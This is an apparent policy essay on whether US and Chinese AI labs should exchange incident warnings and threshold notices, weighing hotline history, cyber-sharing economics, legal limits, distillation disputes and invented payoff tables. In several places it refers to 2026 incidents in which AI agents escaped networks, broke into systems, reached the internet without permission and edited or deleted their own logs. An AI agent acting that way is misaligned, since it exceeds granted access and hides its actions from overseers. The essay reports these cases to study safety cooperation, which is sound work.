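The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because their diplomats' messages had been dangerously slow during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving telegrams to a messenger and hoping he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on his way to the telegraph office. Leaders used the hotline in crises including the Six Day War and the aftermath of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

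The United States and China opened a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added the defence telephone link in 2008. The hotline calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 came after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. Karson and Koh add two later cases:

- In 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China left the defence link dormant. It never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related military dialogues in protest, which made the link useless in practice.
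- In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the defence link lay dormant again.

The defence link between the United States and China has at least one reported success. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Ruhl cautions that most crisis calls are secret, and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline to see whether it would have gone worse. Failures may therefore be easier to find than successes, because a refusal to answer is public but a reassuring conversation may stay classified for decades.

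China has repeatedly used silence to express displeasure, and it may not make an exception for AI. This is a serious problem for spillover warnings. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's computer systems during a dispute over Taiwan, the government channel might be unavailable when it was needed.

A warning about a shared fault is less exposed to this, because nobody has to answer it, it is still useful if it arrives a day late, and it doesn't have to go through the leaders whose quarrel has closed the line. Nuclear security offers some encouragement on the last point, as US and Chinese experts have kept meeting even though strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject. They met on 28 and 29 July 2026 at a centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier, and have met several times since 2018, according to NTI (2026),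 an American non-profit that helps to run the talks. The organisers have an interest in presenting the talks as worthwhile.

Beyond emergency calls, Ruhl suggests an agreement, modelled on the 1971 one, that could include notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI. The analogy with missile launches is weak for training runs, because a launch is visible from space, while a notice that a lab has begun a large training run might tell its rival something it could not otherwise see.

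### Cyber threats and free riders

Unlike most nuclear operators, firms that share information about cyberattacks are ordinary commercial competitors. The standard economic analysis is *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn. When firms share what they learn, each can reach the same level of security for less money, because it benefits from the others' spending. But each firm would like to receive information without supplying any. Without a reward for sharing or a penalty for refusing, sharing breaks down and firms invest too little in security.

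A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two firms each want protection worth $10 million. If one shares, the other gets protection worth a quarter of whatever the sharer spends. Each firm then pays for the protection it still lacks:

| | The other firm shares | The other firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | Spends $8 million | Spends $10 million |
| This firm refuses | Spends $7.5 million | Spends $10 million |

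If both firms share, each spends $8 million and gets another $2 million of protection from its competitor. If only one firm stops sharing, its competitor has to spend the full $10 million. A quarter of that spending still benefits the firm that stopped, so it needs to spend only $7.5 million. In this example, a firm never does worse by refusing to share, and it always does better if sharing costs anything. Both firms can therefore end up spending $10 million, although both would prefer to spend $8 million.

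The example leaves out two features of warnings between labs that make free riding less attractive. A firm in the example that receives nothing knows what it lacks and can buy the missing protection, but the lab in Hangzhou doesn't know that its agents may be editing their logs, so it may spend nothing on the problem. A lab that could suffer from its rival's catastrophe also has some reason to send a warning even if it never gets one back.

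Evidence on what members contribute is mixed. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers that published a list of malicious internet domains during the pandemic. Industry sources already had most of the domains on the list. Members submitted domains of their own, but the coalition's automated quality check rejected many of them.

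The check kept false alarms rare, but it also pushed the list towards ordinary fraud, against which other defences already existed. Only 1.4 to 3.6% of the listed domains concerned COVID-19, where the coalition was much more useful. *Helping hands* reports that existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of all the listed domains when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-related ones. So of every 1,000 domains on the list, roughly 10 to 27 were COVID-related ones that existing systems had missed.

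These percentages give a rough estimate of n, the chance that a recipient would not otherwise learn of a hazard in time. They put n at about 0.42 for the whole list and 0.75 for the subject the volunteers had set out to cover. It would be lower if the existing systems caught up within a few days, and higher for recipients who didn't use those systems. The percentages don't show how many attacks the list stopped, but they suggest that a sharing group adds most when it concentrates on a new kind of threat, and that it can lose this advantage by accepting only what others can already confirm. A channel between labs that carried only well-established faults would have the same weakness.

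The volunteers were not competitors protecting a business, so free riding may be a bigger problem among companies. American frontier labs exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but the public can't see who contributes what. Much of the information in both settings is about outside attackers. Companies can report attacks by criminals more easily than signs of loss of control, which are more embarrassing because they involve a company's own product misbehaving.

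### Where the comparisons break down

A nuclear lock is separate from the explosive, so American officials could explain it without helping anyone build a better bomb. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from capability, and RAND gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil whatever values the raters have. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs that were no safer. Chinese researchers would probably discover many of these techniques themselves, but RAND argues that even a lead of a few months could be valuable.

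RAND therefore recommends that the United States and China avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as incident reporting and the definition of red lines. It adds that the United States could learn something in return, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. This is a reasonable way to limit the security risk, but an incident report can also contain technical information, such as how an agent escaped its network.

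Commercial competition also changes who makes the decision. The government that shared the nuclear locks could weigh the whole country's safety against the drawbacks of sharing, while a company deciding whether to warn a rival has to think about customers, investors and lawsuits. Nuclear operators and cybersecurity teams have shown that companies can share information regularly, but no case here combines direct commercial competition, rival governments and a technology that both governments consider vital to their power.

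AI faults are also poorly understood. Weapons engineers knew what a coded lock was supposed to do and could test whether it worked. Reactor operators can trace most failures to a valve, a procedure or a decision, and then tell other plants what to change. The San Francisco engineers may know which password their agent used but not why it deleted the record. They can tell Hangzhou what to look for, but they may not be sure that their own repair has removed the behaviour.

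## What if one side gives more than it gets?

The San Francisco engineers want to know why their agent deleted its record, and a lab that had seen something similar might be able to tell them. The Hangzhou lab may never do so. It may have had fewer problems so far, or the law may forbid it to share what it knows. Its engineers may not find the behaviour alarming, or they may have orders to say nothing. The San Francisco engineers can't tell which reason applies, because in every case they receive no message. But these reasons affect the three candidate messages differently.

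| Asymmetry | Shared terminology | Warning | Threshold notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the leader meets new dangers first | Hardly any effect | The leader sends more | The leader sends earlier and reveals more |
| Law: each state limits or reads what its labs send | Hardly any effect | Matters if the warning describes a software flaw | Matters a lot, especially for American labs |
| Perceived danger: one side worries less about runaway AI | Changes which events a term covers | Fewer warnings sent, and fewer acted on | Small effect for cyberattacks, which worry both sides |
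| Candour: one side hides serious failures | No effect | Large effect, mostly after an accident | Smaller effect, because a public release exposes the truth |

### The leader has more to tell

All the labs in the 2026 break-ins were American, and American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. If a danger appears only above a certain level of ability, an American lab will usually encounter it first. A Chinese lab's warning about the same fault would tend to arrive after the American lab had fixed it.

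"When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," President Trump told reporters on 26 September, just after his summit with Xi, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said three days later that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. He had moved some way from this position by November, when he announced the "joint guardrails". Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks.

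Trump's rule is reasonable for anything that would help a rival catch up, which includes some threshold notices and most testing methods. It is much less convincing for a warning, because the American lead doesn't shrink when a lab in Hangzhou compares its logs with an independent record.

American companies have so far followed something like his rule. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos to help about 150 organisations in 15 countries repair their software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that none of these organisations was Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. But a lab could refuse to share the model itself and still send a three-sentence warning.

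The flow of knowledge might be less one-sided than the gap in capability suggests. About 70% of the models on Hugging Face that were adapted from an existing model now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Chinese developers can't see what others do with a downloaded model, but they can study the adapted versions that people publish, and they have more reason to do so than American labs. China may also be less far behind in finding dangers than in building models. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks resembled his own company's.

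### What the law does to a message

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An American lab that writes to a lab in Hangzhou should therefore assume that Chinese intelligence agencies can obtain the message.

A Chinese rule on software flaws is more specific. Since September 2021, it has required companies to report security flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. It also bars people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

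The ministry takes early reporting seriously. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that much of the world's software uses, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry then suspended the company for six months from a partnership on cyber threats, reportedly because it had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba didn't make the tool, so by telling its maintainers, the engineer had arguably followed the usual practice of security researchers.

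It is harder to establish whether the state uses reported flaws for attacks. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 observed that state-backed groups in China were exploiting a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and judged that the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Cary and Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach bodies connected with China's intelligence service. This doesn't prove that any particular flaw reached the intelligence service, but a cautious sender would assume that it could. The United States also has a procedure for keeping some flaws secret, so the Chinese practice is unusual mainly in requiring companies to supply them.

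If OpenAI had told a Chinese lab which unrepaired flaw its agents had used to reach the internet, the Chinese state might have learned the details before the product's maker had a fix. The ban on sending such details abroad also means that a lab in Hangzhou might be unable to answer a detailed warning with one of its own, even if its engineers wanted to. A warning can avoid most of these problems by describing behaviour. For example, "Our agent deleted its record" doesn't identify a flaw in anybody's product. Further limits may follow. An episode of the Trivium China Podcast discusses reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese labs release model weights.

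American labs have legal troubles too, and their government can act suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users, MacCarthy and Schonander report. After that experience, Anthropic's lawyers would probably want official approval before an engineer told a Chinese lab anything about how Mythos 5 misbehaves.

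Demanding reciprocity can add to the antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on collusion, applies to agreements between companies. A lab that sends a warning and asks for nothing back hasn't made an agreement, so its lawyers can defend the message fairly easily. They would have more trouble defending a promise to exchange threshold notices, especially if each notice included a sentence such as "we have stopped internal use until the new safeguards are in place". Competitors that regularly tell each other when they are slowing down could look as if they have agreed to slow down.

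Chinese engineers also have to consider who else will read what they send. In September, three American security agencies urged AI companies to share intelligence across organisations about Chinese activity. A lab in Hangzhou that disclosed a weakness to one in San Francisco could not be confident that the American lab would keep it private.

### Different worries

Chan thinks American safety experts too often assume that China shares their fears. Leading American labs are trying to use AI to build better AI, and some of their leaders believe this could soon get beyond human control. Chinese labs are working on the same thing, but they have less computing power and expect any loss of control to be a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and children who become dependent on a chatbot.

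This could reduce both *a*, the chance that a Chinese lab acts on a warning, and the number of warnings that the lab sends. But engineers can check a log whatever they believe about self-improving AI. An engineer who thinks runaway AI is fifty years away still doesn't want an agent in the company's payroll system. Chinese officials have already reacted to practical problems of this kind. When many people downloaded OpenClaw, an AI agent, the authorities quickly warned that such tools could leak users' data.

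Many Chinese scholars worry about losing control of AI. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that this could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks that cross borders. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have begun to talk publicly about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work, and emphasise safety testing when they do.

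Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, offers a way to reconcile these accounts. She told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, Chinese engineers might well act on a warning about a fault but ignore one that came with advice to slow down. But most of the evidence comes from scholars, officials and company leaders, not from the people who would have to search the logs.

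It is also hard to judge which lab has given more when the labs worry about different things. Suppose the Hangzhou lab reports a trick that gets a chatbot to discuss Tiananmen Square. Chinese regulators would consider this serious, but an American lab would have no use for it. The Hangzhou lab could honestly believe that its report was a fair exchange for the warning about the logs.

### Who stays silent after an accident?

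The Trivium China Podcast episode with Schaefer discusses how Beijing's approach to open-weight models could change after a major security incident. Judging by China's handling of COVID-19, Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened. Warnings would then stop when American labs most needed them.

The comparison is plausible but indirect, because it concerns health officials in a pandemic, while a lab that has caught an agent editing its logs has no disaster to cover up. No Chinese lab has disclosed a break-in by its own agents. Outsiders can't tell whether none has happened, nobody noticed, or somebody decided to keep quiet.

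American companies aren't reliably candid themselves. Google stayed silent about its Gemini case for about seven weeks, although OpenAI and Anthropic published within days of identifying their incidents. The important difference between the countries may be the pressure on a company that would rather stay silent. An American lab faces reporters, victims who publish their own accounts, and awkward questions when competitors disclose their own incidents. A Chinese lab has less to fear from the press, and the government could order the victims to stay silent as well.

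Individual researchers can have reasons to stay silent even when their employers don't. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some need assurance that a technical discussion won't make later travel harder. A lab also has to consider how the other country might use its admission of a fault. The China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned Claude from internal use. An American lab might wonder whether a fault it volunteered would become the database's next entry.

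### The quarrel over distillation

Many Americans believe that Chinese labs have already taken far more than they have given. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models, a practice called distillation, on an industrial scale and "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of their strategy and says DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

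China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson said distillation was a normal technical practice that American firms also use, and that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. American firms also distil one another's models. Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI used OpenAI's outputs in training (Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026)).

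The ministry's reply is part denial and part defence. If distillation is a common and neutral practice, the Chinese companies may have done much of what the agencies describe, and the argument is about whether it was wrong. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale and targets of the companies' distillation and to how the companies allegedly got round access restrictions.

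None of this makes a short warning more dangerous to send. Distillation requires an enormous number of answers from a model, while a warning is perhaps sixty words written by a person. A threshold notice is a little riskier because a competitor could learn from it which new model is worth querying, but the competitor could normally learn that from the publicity around a release anyway.

The quarrel does more harm to trust. The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. This may be a sensible defence, but engineers in Hangzhou reading this advice could reasonably wonder whether American labs would alter a warning too. They can check a warning against their own logs, but they have no similar protection against a false threshold notice.

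### Does a message need anything in return?

A lab that sends a message gains from it, even if it gets nothing back, when the message prevents an accident that would also have harmed that lab. People who complain about unequal giving overlook this gain because they count only what the sender receives in return.

Suppose each lab has one warning it could send. As in the earlier example, sending it is worth $300 million to the sender, because an accident at the rival would harm both, and has a security cost of $100 million. Say that receiving a warning is worth $400 million, since an accident does most harm at home. Each cell gives San Francisco's gain and then Hangzhou's, in millions of dollars:

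| Warnings | Hangzhou sends | Hangzhou stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco sends | 600, 600 | 200, 400 |
| San Francisco stays silent | 400, 200 | 0, 0 |

The San Francisco lab is $200 million better off if it sends its warning, whatever the Hangzhou lab does. A warning in return would be a further benefit.

San Francisco doesn't need to like its rival either. Even if it resents Hangzhou's $400 million gain, sending still pays as long as it counts each dollar of that gain as a loss to itself of less than 50 cents.

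Sending a threshold notice, by contrast, was worth only 0.45% of L, or $45 million, in the earlier example. Suppose the notice's security cost is $150 million and receiving one is worth $250 million, partly because it shows how far the rival has got.

| Threshold notices | Hangzhou sends | Hangzhou stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco sends | 145, 145 | −105, 250 |
| San Francisco stays silent | 250, −105 | 0, 0 |

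Each lab now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, although both would prefer an exchange to silence. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is the disclosure game in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*.

All these figures are invented, and different ones would move a message from one table to the other. The warning is worth 3% of L to its sender, so with a security cost of $100 million it pays for itself only if L is above about $3.3 billion. A company that counts only its own losses, not the country's, might put L well below that and so want something in return even for a warning. A threshold notice can also pay for itself if hardly anybody is testing for the dangerous ability, because it is then worth 2.25% of L, or $225 million, which is more than its cost here.

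There is also a reasonable argument for demanding a return even when the sender would benefit without one. Suppose Hangzhou would never send a warning unprompted. San Francisco could threaten to withhold its own warning until Hangzhou agreed to an exchange. San Francisco would gain $600 million if the threat worked, nothing if it failed, and $200 million if it sent the warning without making the threat. So the threat is the better choice if its chance of working is greater than one in three.

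But San Francisco's threat to withhold its warning is weak, because carrying it out would cost San Francisco $200 million, and Hangzhou can work that out. Hangzhou may also have no useful warning to trade that week, and San Francisco's warning loses value while the two sides negotiate. San Francisco would do better to bargain with something it can withhold without hurting itself, such as technical detail. In the earlier example, technical detail added 3% of L to the security cost and only 1.8% to the benefit, so San Francisco would not give it away but might exchange it for similar detail from Hangzhou.

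### Ways to make an exchange more equal

Labs could exchange threshold notices in matched steps. The San Francisco lab names the domain, such as cyberattacks, and waits for the Hangzhou lab to do the same. Then each gives the level its model has reached, and finally the name of a test. If each step costs the same and the Hangzhou lab stops after receiving the first, the San Francisco lab loses $35 million instead of the $105 million it would have lost by sending all three details at once. Matching works badly for warnings, because a lab that waits its turn may be withholding something urgent.

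Repeating the exchange helps even more. In the table, a lab that withholds a notice from a partner who sent one gains an extra $105 million once. If the partner then stops sending for good, the lab loses $145 million in every later round. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if each round has at least a 42% chance of leading to another. Two labs that expect to compete for years should easily meet that condition, but it is hard to meet for a lab that believes it is about to win, which also has the most important notice to give. Governments could benefit from repeated exchange too, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case for regular contact between Washington and Beijing.

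Repetition works only if each lab can tell whether the other has kept the agreement. A lab can usually tell, eventually, when its rival has failed to send a threshold notice. If Hangzhou releases a model that breaks into well-defended systems and sent no notice beforehand, San Francisco will know within days. But San Francisco might never learn of a withheld warning, because the evidence is in Hangzhou's private logs. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* suggests two remedies for poor monitoring between firms: an outside assessor can rate how well each firm complies, or the firms can compare their impressions of one another. Two labs have no third member to compare impressions with, and neither would want an assessor reading its logs. Fortunately, the messages that are hardest to monitor often benefit the sender even if it gets nothing back.

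Another approach is conditional disclosure, in which a side reveals something only if the other side commits to a suitable response. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) models the players as computer programs that can read each other's code. Private information often prevents such players from reaching a deal that both would like, but a player that reveals everything can be exploited. So each program discloses its secret only to a program whose code shows that it will disclose in turn and won't exploit what it learns. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the players can then do as well as if neither had secrets.

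A lab in San Francisco can't inspect the intentions of a lab in Hangzhou the way one program can read another's code, but an intermediary could partly make up for this. Each lab would send it a sealed answer to the same question, such as "Has any of your models reached this level of cyberattack ability?", and the intermediary would release both answers or neither.

The intermediary should release the answers once both labs have responded, whatever the answers are. If it released them only when both were "yes", the leader's notice would arrive after the follower had caught up, too late to be useful. Even with the right release rule, the San Francisco lab can't stop the Hangzhou lab from using the answer to compete. The programs solve that part of the problem by reading code.

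The simplest remedy is for both labs to promise to report the same kinds of event, rather than the same number. Neither would complain if one reported six in a year and the other reported one. This suits a leading lab that encounters more dangers, as well as a lab that runs more tests and therefore finds more rare faults. The weakness is that a lab reporting few events could be either lucky or hiding some.

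The choice of categories can also hide an imbalance. A duty to give notice before publishing a powerful model's weights would be worded the same for every lab, but it would apply mostly to Chinese labs, because most leading American models are closed.

### Reciprocity without a bargain

Several American specialists want the governments to avoid bargaining. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side in the official dialogue should describe the risks it sees and the methods it uses against them, without trading concessions. The other side could then adopt whatever it found useful. They call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Sheehan. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi about keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's.

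They are arguing partly against Chris McGuire, who wants the talks to produce some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They think this treats a technical exchange as arms control, and that any red lines should wait until the two sides have built some trust.

Singer rejects a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. At talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted. Singer would let the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge they give a model.

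Keeping chips out of the exchange is practical because if warnings depended on trade concessions, any new chip rule could stop them. But the separation suits the United States better than China, because Washington can keep its controls and still receive whatever China sends. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, though she doesn't ask for the existing controls to be lifted.

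Chinese officials and scholars want reciprocity, though not necessarily a trade of concessions. In its statement on distillation, the commerce ministry offered discussions based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchange on incident reports, testing methods and several other subjects, but says China won't be "folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone has defined.

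Labs could meet her condition fairly easily. A warning that describes behaviour doesn't depend on anybody's framework. For threshold notices, each lab could use the levels in its own country's published documents. A San Francisco lab would report "Critical" as OpenAI defines it, and a Hangzhou lab would report a yellow or red line as Shanghai AI Laboratory defines it. The two scales don't match, so each reader would have to look up the other side's definitions. That seems a minor inconvenience if Chinese labs would otherwise refuse to take part.

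Specialists disagree about whether even this has to wait for trust. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said the dialogue would gain substance only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun said in the same article that an incident alert requires no strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Chen was thinking of subjects such as AI weapons and distillation, where a false promise could do serious harm. For a warning about a shared fault, Sun has the better argument, because the receiver can check its own systems and the sender may gain even if it gets no reply.

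## Could the exchange be negligible or harmful?

Sun's case for an alert without trust depends on two assumptions, that a warning changes what the receiver does and that it leaves nobody worse off. Critics doubt both. Some think labs already know the dangers and race anyway, so a warning would change nothing. Others expect rivals to use the exchange to mislead each other, spy, or delay stronger measures.

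### Do labs take risks because they don't know better?

A lab can understand a danger and still accept it, because waiting would lose customers to a competitor. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and inducing others to race too. Anthropic's chief executive is already well informed about the dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If those people are choosing to race, a one-sentence message from a lab in Hangzhou about someone's logs won't slow them down.

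Anthropic's behaviour in autumn 2026 only partly fits this account. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down, and said that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check a lab's safety practices and report incidents. By 30 November, Anthropic had postponed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

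One lab changed its training schedule after another lab's disclosure, but the link between the two events is weak. Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause of the delay. The eleven weeks since his first essay had also included political argument and preparations for a stock-market listing.

Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary critical of Amodei, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google could learn from break-ins by its own model as well as by OpenAI's. It may have made its repairs and still met its launch dates, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the break-ins.

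Competition makes some responses much harder than others. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is 12% of a twelve-month lead, or 23% of a six-month one. Anthropic's search of its test records in July took about a day, or roughly half a percent of a six-month lead. The objection is therefore strong against messages meant to slow a rival down, but weak against a request to search. It becomes strong again if the search finds a problem that is slow or expensive to fix. If engineers in Hangzhou discover two weeks before a launch that only retraining will stop their agent from editing its logs, they may well fail to persuade their managers to retrain it.

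To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether each lab searched after a rival's disclosure, what it found, and whether it moved a launch date as a result. The 2026 record contains searches and one postponed training run, but no clear case of a lab delaying a launch to repair a fault a rival had disclosed. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately scaling back their models' hacking abilities. This would be the most relevant case if an American disclosure had prompted it, but the report gives no reason.

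### Would the news come out anyway?

Outsiders sometimes find a fault before the company responsible mentions it. In October, a research team with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, traced the activity to evaluations of third-party models, and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. American engineers learned about the incident and Tencent's explanation without Tencent messaging them.

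A harder version of the objection is that the labs most willing to warn a rival privately would probably publish anyway, while a lab that hides its failures is unlikely to admit them to a competitor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs publish six out of ten faults within a week, would share one more only in private, and hide the other three. A private channel would then reveal one more fault in ten and give a few days' earlier notice of the six.

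But some labs that would never publish a fault might still tell a rival about it. Chan told the news agency AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", because they are already struggling for acceptance abroad. They mainly fear the reaction of customers and the press, and a private, anonymous message carries less of that risk.

The Frontier Model Forum could show how often this happens by publishing how many of its members' warnings later became public, and after how many days. If nearly all became public within a week, the objection would hold for American labs, and probably for any channel to China as well.

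### Would a lab report its worst case?

The more serious a failure is, the more a lab loses by admitting it. Labs might therefore report trivial faults and withhold the one that leads to a catastrophe. Suppose nine of a lab's ten faults each account for 2% of the expected loss, and the tenth accounts for 82%. If the lab reports only the first nine, it discloses 90% of its faults, but those faults account for only 18% of the expected loss.

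The Tencent case fits this worry, since the company commented only after outsiders had reported its agents. American security companies, not Moonshot AI, also revealed that the Beijing startup's Kimi models had found ways to get online when they shouldn't have.

Serious failures often begin with something minor, though. Eight weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and nobody yet had much to be embarrassed about. A lab could report such a sign before the pressure to hide it builds up, but only if its staff recognise it early. If they understand it only after the damage, as OpenAI's did, they have to decide whether to report it under that pressure.

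Measuring how much labs hide requires comparing what they reported with what others later discovered. Embedded evaluators could do this inside American labs. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman committed OpenAI to admitting them as well. For Chinese labs, outsiders would still depend on leaks, victims and researchers like those who noticed Tencent's agents.

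### Should governments do this instead?

Governments can reach every lab in their country, and only they can credibly deny an attack. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that officials may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand. The September summit at least addressed both AI safety and military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, alongside their agreement on AI safety, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

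Spillover warnings therefore belong with governments. For shared faults, though, the official route is slow. An article by the Korean journalist 최, *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the two governments had planned to start official talks after their May summit, but disputes over scope and timing delayed the talks. Negotiators hoped to agree on a basic framework by the Shenzhen summit and settle the operating details later. A lab that found a fault in June would have had no official channel for the rest of the summer.

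The same sources said the governments were considering a standing body that would include research institutions and industry. If they create it, the choice between governments and labs may matter less, because engineers could use the official route themselves.

Both governments could test their channel with a drill. Each would send a fictitious warning and measure how long it takes to reach an engineer at a lab in the other country. If it takes a day, a separate line between labs adds little. If it takes three weeks, or the warning never arrives, the labs have good reason to write to each other.

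### Cheap talk

Suppose the San Francisco lab writes to the Hangzhou lab, "Our newest agent tried to escape. You should stop training yours." The message takes no effort to write, and if the Hangzhou lab obeys, the San Francisco lab gains time on its rival whether or not the story is true.

Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, don't bind the sender and include no proof. Cheap talk can still be informative if both sides want the same outcome. Two friends who want to meet can tell each other where they are. But if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, honest and dishonest senders will write the same sentence, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

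Most real cases are in between, because the receiver doesn't know which kind of sender it is dealing with. Say Hangzhou's engineers think there is a 10% chance that their agents have a certain fault. An honest sender would warn them only if they do, and a dishonest one would warn them either way. The value of a warning then depends on how likely the sender is to be dishonest:

| Chance that the sender is dishonest | Chance that the warning is true |
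|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

If stopping for six weeks would cost Hangzhou $200 million and, if the warning is true, avert a loss of $1 billion, it should stop only if the warning is at least 20% likely to be true. If the sender is as likely to be dishonest as honest, Hangzhou will ignore even a true warning from an honest sender, because a dishonest one might have sent the same warning.

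A search takes much less effort, and in the earlier example it was worthwhile at any chance above 2%. The engineers should search even in the bottom row, because the warning pointed them to a check that was worth making anyway.

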